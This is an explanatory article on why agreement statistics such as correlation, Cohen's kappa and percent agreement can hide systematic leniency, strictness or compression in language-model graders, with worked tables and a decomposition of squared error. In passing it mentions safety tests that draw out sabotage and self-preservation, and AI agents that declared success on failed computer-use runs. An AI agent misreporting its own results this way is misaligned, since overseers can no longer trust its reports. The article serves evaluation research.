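# How agreement statistics can hide systematic bias in automated graders

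## What does it mean for a grader to be reliable and still biased?

An automated grader is a language model that scores or labels the output of another AI system. Papers also call it a judge, an autorater or an LLM-as-a-judge. A developer gives it the text to assess and instructions, usually a rubric (a written list of criteria for each score). The grader returns a number, a label such as "correct" or "violation", or a choice between two answers. Graders mark answers to benchmark questions, compare chatbots' replies, and check transcripts of AI systems at work for rule violations.

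Automated graders are used in place of people mostly because people cost more and take longer, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes in its evaluation of a dental-hygiene chatbot. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes grading by language model as the dominant way of evaluating language models, with hundreds of documented deployments in industry.

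Bloom, an open-source safety-testing tool from the AI company Anthropic, generates scenarios meant to draw out a behaviour such as sabotage or self-preservation and runs an AI system through them. It then passes each transcript to a grader, which scores how strongly the behaviour appeared on a scale of 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) published results for four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 transcripts for each combination of behaviour and model. That makes 19,200 transcripts, far more than a research team could read closely.

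Trust in the grader then rests on comparing its scores with human scores, called reference scores, on a small sample. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand, had 11 models score the same 40, and computed a rank correlation for each model, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the items in the same order. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, at 0.86. The team also sorted the scores into low, medium and high bands, found that Opus and the humans agreed most in the low and high bands, and looked for a pattern in the few large disagreements but found none. These extra checks arguably matter more than the 0.86 for a result that counts transcripts above a cutoff, because a grader can put transcripts in the right order and still give too many or too few of them a score of at least 7.

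*Metric Match* (2026) describes the same routine as common practice. Researchers compare the grader with a subset of human responses, compute an index (intraclass correlation, Krippendorff's alpha, or a rank correlation), and decide whether the grader can stand in for humans. According to Norman and colleagues, the established benchmarks for graders give the most prominence to an even simpler measure, the percentage of items on which grader and human match.

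A grader can have a high agreement rate even when nearly all its mistakes run one way. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests AI systems on questions about statutes, compared its grader with human judgments of GPT-4o's answers and found 88.3% agreement. In 10.8% of cases the grader rejected an answer that the humans accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that they rejected. As a result, GPT-4o's accuracy was 72.0% by the humans' judgments but 62.1% by the grader's. *Beyond Case Law* correctly concludes that its grader is stricter than people, and gives the example of answers that fit the facts but leave out detail. The agreement rate alone would not have shown whether the grader's accuracy figure was too low, too high or about right.

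### Reliability, agreement and validity

Part of the trouble is inconsistent terminology. Stolarova, Wolf and colleagues (2014) studied how parents and daycare teachers rate toddlers' vocabulary. In their paper, *How to assess and compare inter-rater reliability, agreement and correlation of ratings*, they complained that researchers in their field use the three terms in its title interchangeably.

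A reliable, or precise, measurement gives similar results when repeated. The same grader can score the same items again (test-retest reliability), or a different grader can score them (inter-rater reliability). Validity concerns what the scores mean and whether evidence and theory support how people use them. When a grader replaces human judgment, its validity depends largely on whether it gives the scores that competent humans would have given, allowing for disagreement among those humans.

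A grader must be reliable to be valid, but it can easily be reliable without being valid. Norman and colleagues tested this on graders that choose the better of two answers, showing each pair in both orders. An unbiased grader should then pick the first answer about half the time. Two of their graders, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but deviated from an even split by 19 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively. In the extreme case, a grader that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, but its choices would provide no information about the answers' quality. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* recounts a related finding about two small graders whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) finds extensive work on repeatability but limited attention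 to whether graders' scores measure what they are supposed to measure.

"Agreement" between two raters can mean consistency or absolute agreement. Raters are consistent if they put the items in the same order, or if their scores differ by a constant amount. They agree absolutely if they give the same scores. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains when the difference matters. Suppose one rater scores every face higher than another does, but both rank the faces in the same order. The gap doesn't matter to a researcher who wants the most and least attractive faces in a set, but it does to one who wants all faces above a fixed score. Likewise, ranking chatbots requires consistency, provided the grader treats them all alike, while counting transcripts that score 7 or more requires absolute agreement.

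Raters can be in absolute agreement and still be wrong. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a review of how employers assess nurses, describes ratings from nursing homes on which independent raters converged. The ratings clustered at the lenient end, which suggests a shared bias.

### Offset, compression and random error

Researchers studied rater error long before language models existed. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) followed three-quarters of a century of such research. *Detecting Rater Effects with a Multi-Faceted Rating Scale Model* (1997) places the most commonly cited effects on three scales: harsh to lenient, central to extreme, and accurate to random. These effects correspond closely to the kinds of error that matter here.

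An offset is a constant difference between the grader's scores and the reference scores. Psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities and attitudes, calls it severity or leniency, and Eckes's *Rater effects* reports that specialists generally consider it the most pervasive and damaging rater effect. A grader compresses scores when it uses a narrower range than the reference, so that poor work scores too high and good work too low. Compression includes both what Eckes calls central tendency, which is crowding around the midpoint of the scale, and restriction of range, which is crowding around some other point. Random error follows no pattern and averages to zero. Offset and compression are systematic bias, meaning error that repeats in the same direction under the same conditions.

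Compression, in which a rater scores bad essays too high and good ones too low, is easy to overlook. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) models a score as the sum of the item's true score, a bias that is constant for each rater, and noise. Such a rater has no constant bias, so the compression is counted as noise in this model.

Language models show these effects too. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied psychometric models to nine language models that rated hate speech. The language models differed systematically from human raters in severity and use of the rating scale, among other things. Sachdeva and Boudol argue that standard evaluation would largely have obscured these differences.

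Three invented graders illustrate the differences. Each scores the same eight answers, which humans have scored on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Scores for the eight answers | Errors (grader minus human) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | |
| Grader A | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | +1, +1, +1, +1, +1, +1, +1, +1 |
| Grader B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | +1, +1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1 |
| Grader C | 2, 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, 3 | +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1 |

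Grader A scores every answer one point higher than the human does. Grader B compresses the scale by raising the 1s and lowering the 4s, but matches the human scores in between. Grader C, which represents random error, scores four answers one point too high and the other four one point too low. The signed error, which is the mean of grader score minus human score, is +1 for A and zero for both B and C.

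These faults need different repairs. Subtracting 1 from every score makes A match the humans exactly. B's scores need stretching, but that can't fully correct them, because B gives the same 2 to answers that the humans scored 1 and 2. No rule based on the score alone can correct C, though averaging several runs may help if the errors differ from run to run. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) makes a similar point about essay graders: a one-point shift and a pull toward the middle can earn similar values on an agreement index, but subtracting a constant corrects only the shift.

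### Splitting the squared error

We can separate these faults with algebra. If g is the grader's score on an answer and h is the human score on the same answer, the mean squared error (MSE) is the average of (g − h)² over all answers.

For any list of numbers, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. Apply this to the differences g − h. Their average is simply the grader's mean minus the humans' mean, so

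MSE = (mean of g − mean of h)² + variance of (g − h).

The variance of a difference depends on the two standard deviations (SD, the usual measure of spread) and on the Pearson correlation r, which measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a rising straight line:

variance of (g − h) = SD₁² + SD₂² − 2·r·SD₁·SD₂,

where SD₁ belongs to the grader and SD₂ to the humans. Now subtract 2·SD₁·SD₂ and add it back. The subtracted copy completes the square (SD₁ − SD₂)², and the added copy combines with the term in r. The result is

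**MSE = (difference of means)² + (SD₁ − SD₂)² + 2·SD₁·SD₂·(1 − r).**

We can call these the offset term, the spread term and the correlation term. The sum is exact if the standard deviations are computed with the number of answers as the divisor, and slightly off if the divisor is one less, which is the default in many statistics programs.

The identity comes from fields unrelated to language models. *Comparing Simulated and Measured Values Using Mean Squared Deviation and its Components* (Kobayashi and Salam, 2000) proposed it for comparing a simulation's output with measurements. *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* (Gupta, Kling and colleagues, 2009) used it on models that predict river flow from rainfall. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proves it in a machine-learning setting and notes that it holds for any model that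 predicts a number.

In the worked example, the standard deviation is 1.118 for the humans and for A, 0.5 for B and 0.866 for C. The product r·SD₁·SD₂ is the covariance, the average product of the two raters' deviations from their own means. It is 1.25 for A and 0.5 for both B and C. For B, the spread term is (0.5 − 1.118)² = 0.38, and the correlation term is 2 × (0.5 × 1.118 − 0.5) = 0.12. The same calculations for A and C give the rest of the table.

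| | Offset term | Spread term | Correlation term | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grader B | 0 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Grader C | 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

A and C have the same total for different reasons. Gupta and colleagues warned hydrologists that many combinations of the three terms add up to the same error, so the total alone is a poor guide to what has gone wrong.

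The terms match the faults well but not perfectly. B contains no random error, yet its correlation term is above zero because merging the 1s with the 2s and the 3s with the 4s turns a straight line into a step. C's average score at each human level is 2, 2, 3, 3, the same as B's, so C also pulls the extremes inward on average, but its scatter in the middle of the scale restores most of the spread that B lacks. Eight answers are too few to tell whether C's inward pull is systematic or due to chance. Still, random error widens the spread of any grader's scores, so a noisy grader can compress the scale with little effect on the spread term.

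Squaring also removes the direction of a bias. A grader one point too strict has the same offset term as A, and one that exaggerates differences can have the same spread term as B. The signed error shows whether a grader is too strict or too lenient, and comparing the two standard deviations shows whether it exaggerates or compresses differences.

Choosing the grader with the lowest total error can favour a biased one. Gupta and colleagues show that, for a given correlation r, squared error is smallest when the spread of the predictions equals r times the spread of the observations, which is too narrow unless r is 1. A developer who tries many grading prompts and keeps the one with the lowest squared error will therefore tend to end up with a compressed grader. That developer would choose B over C, because B has half the error.

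The same test applies to any index that a paper offers as evidence for its grader. It checks which of the three terms can change the index's value, and whether a reader can tell from a lower value which term caused it. An index that responds only to the correlation term would give Grader A a perfect score. An index could respond to all three terms and still give Graders A and C the same score, which is why some papers report the offset next to the agreement figure, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does.

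## Why can a correlation be perfect when every score is wrong?

Researchers often validate a grader by correlating its scores with human scores. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) compares 13 studies that did this. Ten report Pearson's r and three report Spearman's ρ, with values from 0.40 to 0.94 and a median of 0.69. These figures can't show whether the graders were too lenient or too strict, because a correlation stays the same when a grader adds ten points to every score.

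### Three coefficients

Pearson's r is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. For grader scores g and human scores h, with means ḡ and h̄,

r = Σ(g − ḡ)(h − h̄) / √[Σ(g − ḡ)² × Σ(h − h̄)²].

The formula uses only each score's deviation from its rater's mean. Suppose the grader's scores change from g to a + b·g, with b positive. The mean changes in the same way, so a drops out and each deviation g − ḡ becomes b(g − ḡ). The factor b then appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Adding a constant to all the grader's scores, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, therefore leaves r unchanged.

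Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks. The lowest score gets rank 1, the next lowest rank 2, and tied scores share the average of their ranks. Kendall's τ compares the answers two at a time. A pair is concordant if grader and human put its two answers in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / √(P₁ × P₂),

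where P₁ is the number of pairs to which the grader gives two different scores, and P₂ is the same number for the humans. (This version, τ_b, allows for ties.) *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends such measures for ordinal scores, whose steps need not be equal in size.

Any rule that preserves the order of the scores leaves ρ and τ unchanged, because every rank and every concordant pair stays in place. If a grader turned human scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 5, ρ and τ would still be 1, but r would fall to 0.80. On yes/no labels, all three coefficients have the same value, called phi.

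The three invented graders, who scored the same eight answers as the humans, come out as follows.

| | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | Signed error | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A (adds a point) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1 | 1.00 |
| Grader B (compresses) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Grader C (errs at random) | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 | 1.00 |

Grader A gives every answer the wrong score, but its scores correlate perfectly with the humans' scores. For B, r is 4/√(2 × 10) = 0.89, and for C it is 4/√(6 × 10) = 0.52. C puts 15 pairs in the humans' order and 5 in the reverse order, so its τ is (15 − 5)/√(22 × 24) = 0.44.

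B's coefficients are lower because its scoring is coarse, not because it compresses the scores. If B could give decimals and turned the human scores into 1.75, 2.25, 2.75 and 3.25, it would halve every difference between answers and still have an r of 1. B never reverses a pair, but it ties 8 of the 24 pairs that the humans separate, and those ties keep its coefficients below 1. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which tests graders of Russian-language answers, likewise warns that repeated ranks in small samples limit how high ρ can go.

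### Similar correlations, different offsets

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports correlation, absolute error and signed error side by side. A small language model, GPT-2, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and two automated graders running on a local computer scored each answer three times with a common rubric. The human scores used as the reference were very consistent, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of people. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the error, regardless of direction.

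| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.275 (0.145 to 0.405) | 0.340 (0.178 to 0.491) |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.258 (0.145 to 0.367) | 0.303 (0.194 to 0.405) |
| MAE | 27.71 (25.67 to 29.89) | 18.64 (16.96 to 20.45) |
| Signed error | +23.04 (+20.30 to +25.72) | +9.54 (+7.04 to +12.00) |

Both correlations are poor enough to show that neither grader is good. But they are close together, and their intervals overlap heavily, even though one grader is about 23 points too lenient and the other about 10. In the last two rows, LLaMA's upward errors add up to about eleven times its downward errors, and Qwen's add up to about three times its downward errors.

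The results by question type, with 60 answers for each type, show that r and the size of the error are only loosely connected. LLaMA's correlation was 0.592 on factual questions and 0.076 on reasoning questions, yet its MAE was almost the same, at 25.8 and 25.5. Qwen's correlation was highest on factual questions, at 0.678, but its MAE was larger there than on instruction following, where its correlation was only 0.154.

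A grader can also rank items much as a human does but exaggerate the differences between them. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, studied programs that a tool had reconstructed from machine code, before and after a language model made them more readable. On 20 such pairs, a human rated the usefulness of the raw versions at 3.00 out of 5 on average and the improved versions at 4.25. The grader gave 1.30 and 4.75. Spearman's ρ was 0.77, but the grader's gap was 2.8 times as large as the human's. The grader's gap was larger in 17 of the 20 pairs and on all four criteria of the rubric. Only one human rated the programs, and those scores varied considerably when repeated, so it is unclear whether the human or the grader was more accurate. Asjad concludes that developers should calibrate graders on the size of effects as well as on ranking.

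The same problem occurs on a larger scale in essay grading, where *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found a 219-point spread in severity between graders that correlations did not reveal. The statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman raised the problem in medicine in 1986, when they objected to using correlation as evidence that two instruments agree.

Researchers still use correlation to justify a grader whose absolute scores matter. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) built a set of questions that tend to draw biased answers from chatbots. Their grader scores bias from 1 to 5, and they call it a reasonable proxy for human judgment because it correlated well with the judgments of 47 participants. They multiply the bias score by several factors, none above 1, and use 1.8 as the cutoff for a strong question. A bias score of 1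 can't reach that cutoff, but a score of 2 can. A grader that scored everything one point too high could therefore let in questions that elicit no bias, with no change in its correlation. People check the questions that end up in the set, which guards against this error but not the opposite one, in which good questions score too low and are discarded before anyone sees them.

### Adding a second test

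Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tried to close this gap by giving graders two tests. Fifty-four language models scored 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well they matched a known correct answer, and three people also scored each answer. To pass the first test, a grader needed a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. The second test used Cohen's kappa, an agreement rate corrected for chance. A grader passed unless its average kappa with the three people was more than one standard deviation below the people's average kappa with each other.

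Of the 54 graders, 36 passed the first test, and nine of those failed the second. The nine had the lowest correlations among the 36, from 0.800 to 0.823, while the other 27 all had correlations of at least 0.826. A stricter cutoff of 0.825 on the first test would therefore have selected the same 27 graders without kappa, so these results hardly support Han and colleagues' claim that correlation alone is insufficient. Their example of a grader with a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.45, because it scores 0.3 points too low throughout, is hypothetical, and no grader in the study resembles it.

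The second test is still a sensible precaution. A grader on the same three-value scale might raise every 0 to 0.5 and every 0.5 to 1, but leave the 1s alone because there is no higher score. If humans use the three values equally often, this grader has a correlation of 0.87 and passes the first test. Yet it agrees with the humans on only a third of the answers, and its kappa is zero. The results of *Judge's Verdict* suggest that there were no such graders in its sample, where the task was to compare an answer with a known solution. They may be more common where the rubric requires more judgment.

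### The range of quality in the sample

A correlation depends on the answers as well as on the grader. Suppose a grader's score is the human score plus a random error that is unrelated to it, with a standard deviation of e. Then

r = SD₂ / √(SD₂² + e²),

where SD₂ is the standard deviation of the human scores. Let e be 10 points on a 100-point scale. If the sample mixes excellent and terrible answers, so that SD₂ is 20, r is 0.89. With an SD₂ of 10 it is 0.71, and with an SD₂ of 5 it is 0.45. The grader makes errors of the same size in all three cases.

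*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) gives a likely example of low variation reducing a correlation. An automated grader scored the quality of analogies written by three language models under different conditions, and 15 people scored them with the same rubric. Spearman's ρ was 0.81 for one model's texts and 0.50 for another's. The paper attributes the lower value to how little the second model's texts differed between conditions. With 30 texts per model, chance could also explain part of the difference. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports the same problem at the top of the scale, where the grader and humans both gave scores near the maximum, leaving little variation to rank. At the low end, *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) found correlations near zero on Japanese-language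 exam questions. The models' accuracy was about 25% by human marking and there were only four open-ended questions, so these correlations are weak evidence about the grader either way.

The opposite error is to widen the range of scores in a sample and then assume that the resulting agreement holds generally. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) had people rate answers chosen to cover low, middling and high grader scores, and warns that this choice raises agreement on the sample.

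A few extreme cases can produce nearly all of a correlation. Before researchers used language models to grade machine translation, they used simpler formulas and validated these by correlation with human ratings. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed the results of a 2019 competition. Across 22 English–German translation systems, the formula YiSi-2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with human ratings. Two of the systems were far worse than the rest. Without them, the correlation was −0.01, so the formula separated the two bad systems from the rest but was useless for ranking the other twenty. Outliers can also hide a real relationship. For translation from Gujarati into English, the same formula's correlation rose from −0.57 to 0.82 when Mathur and colleagues removed one system whose score was badly wrong.

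### Averages hide errors on single answers

Many validations correlate the average scores of whole systems instead of scores on single answers. This raises the correlation because random errors cancel in an average. Suppose human scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 10 points and the grader adds random error with a standard deviation of 20. On single answers, r is 10/√(10² + 20²) = 0.45. Averaging 400 answers from each system shrinks the error's standard deviation to 20/√400 = 1 point. If the systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 3 points, r becomes 3/√(3² + 1²) = 0.95. Averaging doesn't reduce a constant offset, and the offset doesn't affect r at either level.

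Contreras found a similar rise with real graders. Across five traits, such as how cautious an answer was, the correlation between people and a panel of three graders ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 on 300 single answers, and from 0.38 to 0.78 on the average scores of 25 models.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) shows a sharper contrast. Han and Kim took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and had five graders judge the same pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both ranked the nine systems almost exactly as the voters did, with a ρ of 0.967. On single comparisons, their kappas with the voters were only 0.27 and 0.30. Part of that disagreement comes from the voters, since each comparison has only one vote and voters can be careless or have unusual tastes. Averaging does not bring every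 grader's ranking close to the voters', as GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a ρ of only 0.217.

Han and Kim also tested whether the rankings could reveal the type of error. They simulated graders that disagreed with the voters as often as the real ones did, but at random. Every real grader's rank correlation fell within the simulated range. With nine systems, a ranking can't distinguish random from systematic disagreement.

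Pooling answers to different prompts creates a similar problem. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a grader chose the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the pooled correlation came from differences between prompts, which are irrelevant when choosing among answers to the same prompt. The grader's choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved.

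### When only the ranking matters

Correlation ignores a shared offset, which is an advantage for a developer who only wants to rank chatbots. A developer who used squared error instead would choose Grader B over Grader A, although only A reproduces the humans' order perfectly.

A high r also means that a simple adjustment can correct most of the grader's errors. After the best straight-line adjustment of the scores, the mean squared error is SD₂²(1 − r²). In the example this is 0 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.92 for C, so r indicates how accurate each grader could be after adjustment.

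*Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (2026) defends its grader because it put the models in the same order as the average of three people did, even though it scored answers about 0.1 to 0.3 points lower. But the comparison covers only three models, and two raters can easily put three models in the same order by luck.

The best evidence comes from Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*. Nine language models answered 400 trivia questions, and 13 graders marked each answer correct or incorrect. Eleven of the graders were language models and two were simple text-matching rules. Some graders with high percentage agreement gave a model an accuracy 10 to 20 points away from the humans' figure. As with the strict grader in *Beyond Case Law*, such gaps arise when most mistakes run one way, and they can't exceed the share of verdicts on which grader and human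 differ. (The paper also says that graders with over 90% agreement can be more than 10 points off, which is impossible if both figures describe the same answers.)

Yet some of the less accurate graders ranked the nine models almost perfectly. A rule that accepts any answer containing the reference text had a ρ of 0.99, and Mistral 7B had a ρ of 0.98. On single answers, they scored only 0.64 and 0.66 on Scott's pi, a chance-corrected index similar to kappa.

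A simple model of leniency in the same paper helps to explain this. It assumes that a grader gives the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise answers "correct" with probability P₊. A model whose true accuracy is s then receives an expected score of

P_c·s + (1 − P_c)·P₊.

For Mistral 7B, Thakur and colleagues estimate P_c at 0.70 and P₊ at 0.87, so a model with true accuracy s gets a score of about 0.70·s + 0.26. A model with a true accuracy of 40% gets 54%, and one with 80% gets 82%. The grader inflates the scores of weak models and shrinks a 40-point gap to 28 points. But the formula is a rising straight line, so the models stay in the right order and their scores correlate perfectly with their true accuracies.

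This holds only if the grader treats all models alike. Gemma 2B, another grader in the study, scored some models above the human figure and others far below it. Han and Kim found that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite all favoured systems from their own providers more than the voters did. Offsets that differ between systems look much like random error in a correlation over pooled answers. A developer can find them by computing the signed error for each system.

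## Does correcting for chance expose a grader that is too lenient?

Many graders return a label, such as safe or unsafe, instead of a score. Percent agreement is a poor check on these graders. If humans find violations in 10 of 100 transcripts, a grader that labels every transcript safe still agrees with them on 90. Researchers therefore use chance-corrected indices, which compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the two raters labelled independently. Most of these indices detect a grader that never flags anything, but they are much worse at detecting one that flags too few violations.

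### How the indices define chance

With two labels, every index is computed from four counts. True positives (TP) are violations the grader flags, and false negatives (FN) are violations it misses. False positives (FP) are safe transcripts it flags, and true negatives (TN) are safe transcripts it passes. For N transcripts, percent agreement is p_o = (TP + TN)/N.

If a flag counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the means h̄ and ḡ are simply the shares of transcripts that the humans and the grader flag. Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi and Gwet's AC1 all have the form

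index = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The three indices differ only in p_e. In the table, m is the average of h̄ and ḡ.

| Index | Chance agreement p_e |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | h̄·ḡ + (1 − h̄)(1 − ḡ) |
| Scott's pi | m² + (1 − m)² |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2m(1 − m) |

Kappa assumes that each rater assigns labels at random from its own marginal distribution. Pi assumes that both raters share one distribution, the average of the two. AC1, from the statistician Kilem Gwet, assumes that raters agree by chance only on items where at least one of them guesses. Its p_e is 0.5 when the two labels are equally common and approaches zero as one label's share approaches 100%. Pi's p_e is always 1 minus AC1's, so it rises from 0.5 toward 1 over the same range.

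The phi coefficient, which is Pearson's r on yes/no labels, has no explicit p_e:

φ = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

It is still zero when the raters label independently, because TP·TN then equals FP·FN.

### Opposite graders with the same kappa

Suppose humans label 100 transcripts and find 50 unsafe and 50 safe. Three graders label the same transcripts.

| | Strict grader | Lenient grader | Even-handed grader |
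|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe transcripts flagged (of 50) | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Safe transcripts flagged (of 50) | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Reported violation rate | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Scott's pi | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Phi | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

All five indices are the same for the lenient grader, which misses 40% of the violations, and the strict grader, which misses none. The even-handed grader has the same kappa as these two biased graders, and its phi and AC1 are lower than theirs. A kappa of 0.60 would satisfy many readers. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), an article on kappa in a nursing journal, gives values above 0.6 as the usual sign of high agreement.

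The strict and lenient graders get the same scores because swapping "safe" and "unsafe" in one grader's counts gives the other's counts, and none of these formulas depends on which label is which. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, point out a related symmetry. Exchanging FP and FN, which is the same as swapping the roles of human and grader, leaves percent agreement, kappa, phi, the rank correlations and F1 unchanged. F1, a common index in machine learning that equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), does change when the labels are renamed, so it is 0.83 for the strict grader and 0.75 for the lenient one.

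On a balanced sample, kappa also contains no information beyond percent agreement. When h̄ is one half, p_e is one half whatever share the grader flags, so kappa is 2p_o − 1.

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing all four counts, or at least precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of violations that the grader flags). Some recent papers look at the direction of errors. The graders in *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark for language models, reproduced human labels with fairly high consistency. But one of them, Fanar, had about 14 false negatives for every false positive with one prompt and 20 with another, while ChatGPT had more false positives than false negatives. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 graders on 1,019 recordings of AI agents operating a computer. The graders shared a bias towards leniency, and far more often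 accepted failed runs in which the agent declared success than rejected successful ones.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 grader designs on marking answers correct or incorrect, and measures leniency as the share of a grader's errors that are false positives. A false positive is a lenient error here because the positive label is "correct", but it would be a strict error if the positive label were "violation". The share is hard to interpret without the error rate, since a grader that makes only two errors, both lenient, scores 100%. It also depends on the sample, because a grader has few chances to accept a wrong answer if nearly all the answers are right.

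### Do mismatched label rates raise or lower kappa?

Two well-known results seem to conflict here. Rao and Callison-Burch show that kappa falls below phi whenever grader and humans flag different shares. Let A = h̄(1 − ḡ) and B = ḡ(1 − h̄). Then

κ/φ = 2√(A·B) / (A + B).

The geometric mean of two positive numbers never exceeds their ordinary mean, so the ratio is at most 1. It equals 1 only if A = B, which means ḡ = h̄. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that kappa penalises a mismatch in rates and phi does not, and they treat the gap between kappa and phi as a measure of that mismatch.

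The gap between kappa and phi is a valid sign of bias but hard to see. In the paper's example, the humans assign the positive label to 50% of the items and the grader to 60%, yet kappa is 0.400 and phi is 0.408. Comparing the two percentages is easier and also shows the direction of the bias.

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described the apparently opposite result in 1990, as the second of two paradoxes. Among tables with the same percent agreement, kappa can be higher when the raters favour opposite labels than when they favour the same one (restated in Hertzberg, Xu and Haber, 2006, *Restricted Quasi-Independent Model Resolves Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa*). In the next table, the humans flag 60 of 100 items in both cases.

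| | Grader flags 70 | Grader flags 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 45 | 25 |
| Only the human flags | 15 | 35 |
| Only the grader flags | 25 | 5 |
| Neither flags | 15 | 35 |
| Percent agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Kappa | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Phi | 0.13 | 0.31 |

The grader that flags 30 items is 30 points away from the human rate, and the one that flags 70 is 10 points away. Yet the first grader's kappa is twice as high.

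Both results are correct because they hold different things fixed. Rao and Callison-Burch compare two indices, kappa and phi, on the same table. Kappa is below phi in both columns, by 2% where the rates are close and by 17% where they are far apart. Feinstein and Cicchetti compare kappa on two tables with the same percent agreement. A grader that leans the opposite way from the humans would agree with them less often by chance, so the same 60% agreement would give a higher kappa.

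Ted Byrt, Janet Bishop and John Carlin proposed two companion figures in 1993 that make this explicit. Their prevalence index is PI = (TP − TN)/N, and their bias index is BI = (FP − FN)/N. In these terms, kappa's chance agreement is

p_e = ½(1 + PI² − BI²).

For a given percent agreement, a larger prevalence index therefore lowers kappa and a larger bias index raises it. For yes/no labels, the bias index equals the signed error, ḡ − h̄, which is +0.20 for the strict grader above and −0.20 for the lenient one. The formula for kappa uses only the square of the bias index, so kappa doesn't show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient.

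The strict grader in *Beyond Case Law* rejected good answers twelve times as often as it accepted bad ones. Its kappa, calculated from the published percentages, is 0.74. A grader with the same 88.3% agreement but errors split evenly between the two types would have a lower kappa, 0.71.

One-sided errors can raise or lower kappa, depending on which label is more common. Each grader in the next table makes 10 errors on 100 transcripts, all in one direction, so percent agreement is always 90%.

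| Share of transcripts that are unsafe | Kappa if all errors are misses | Kappa if all errors are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Kappa is lower for the lenient grader when violations are rare, as they usually are in safety testing, but the same leniency produces the higher kappa when the test set is mostly violations. A reader who sees a kappa of 0.62 can't tell whether leniency, random error or the make-up of the sample caused it.

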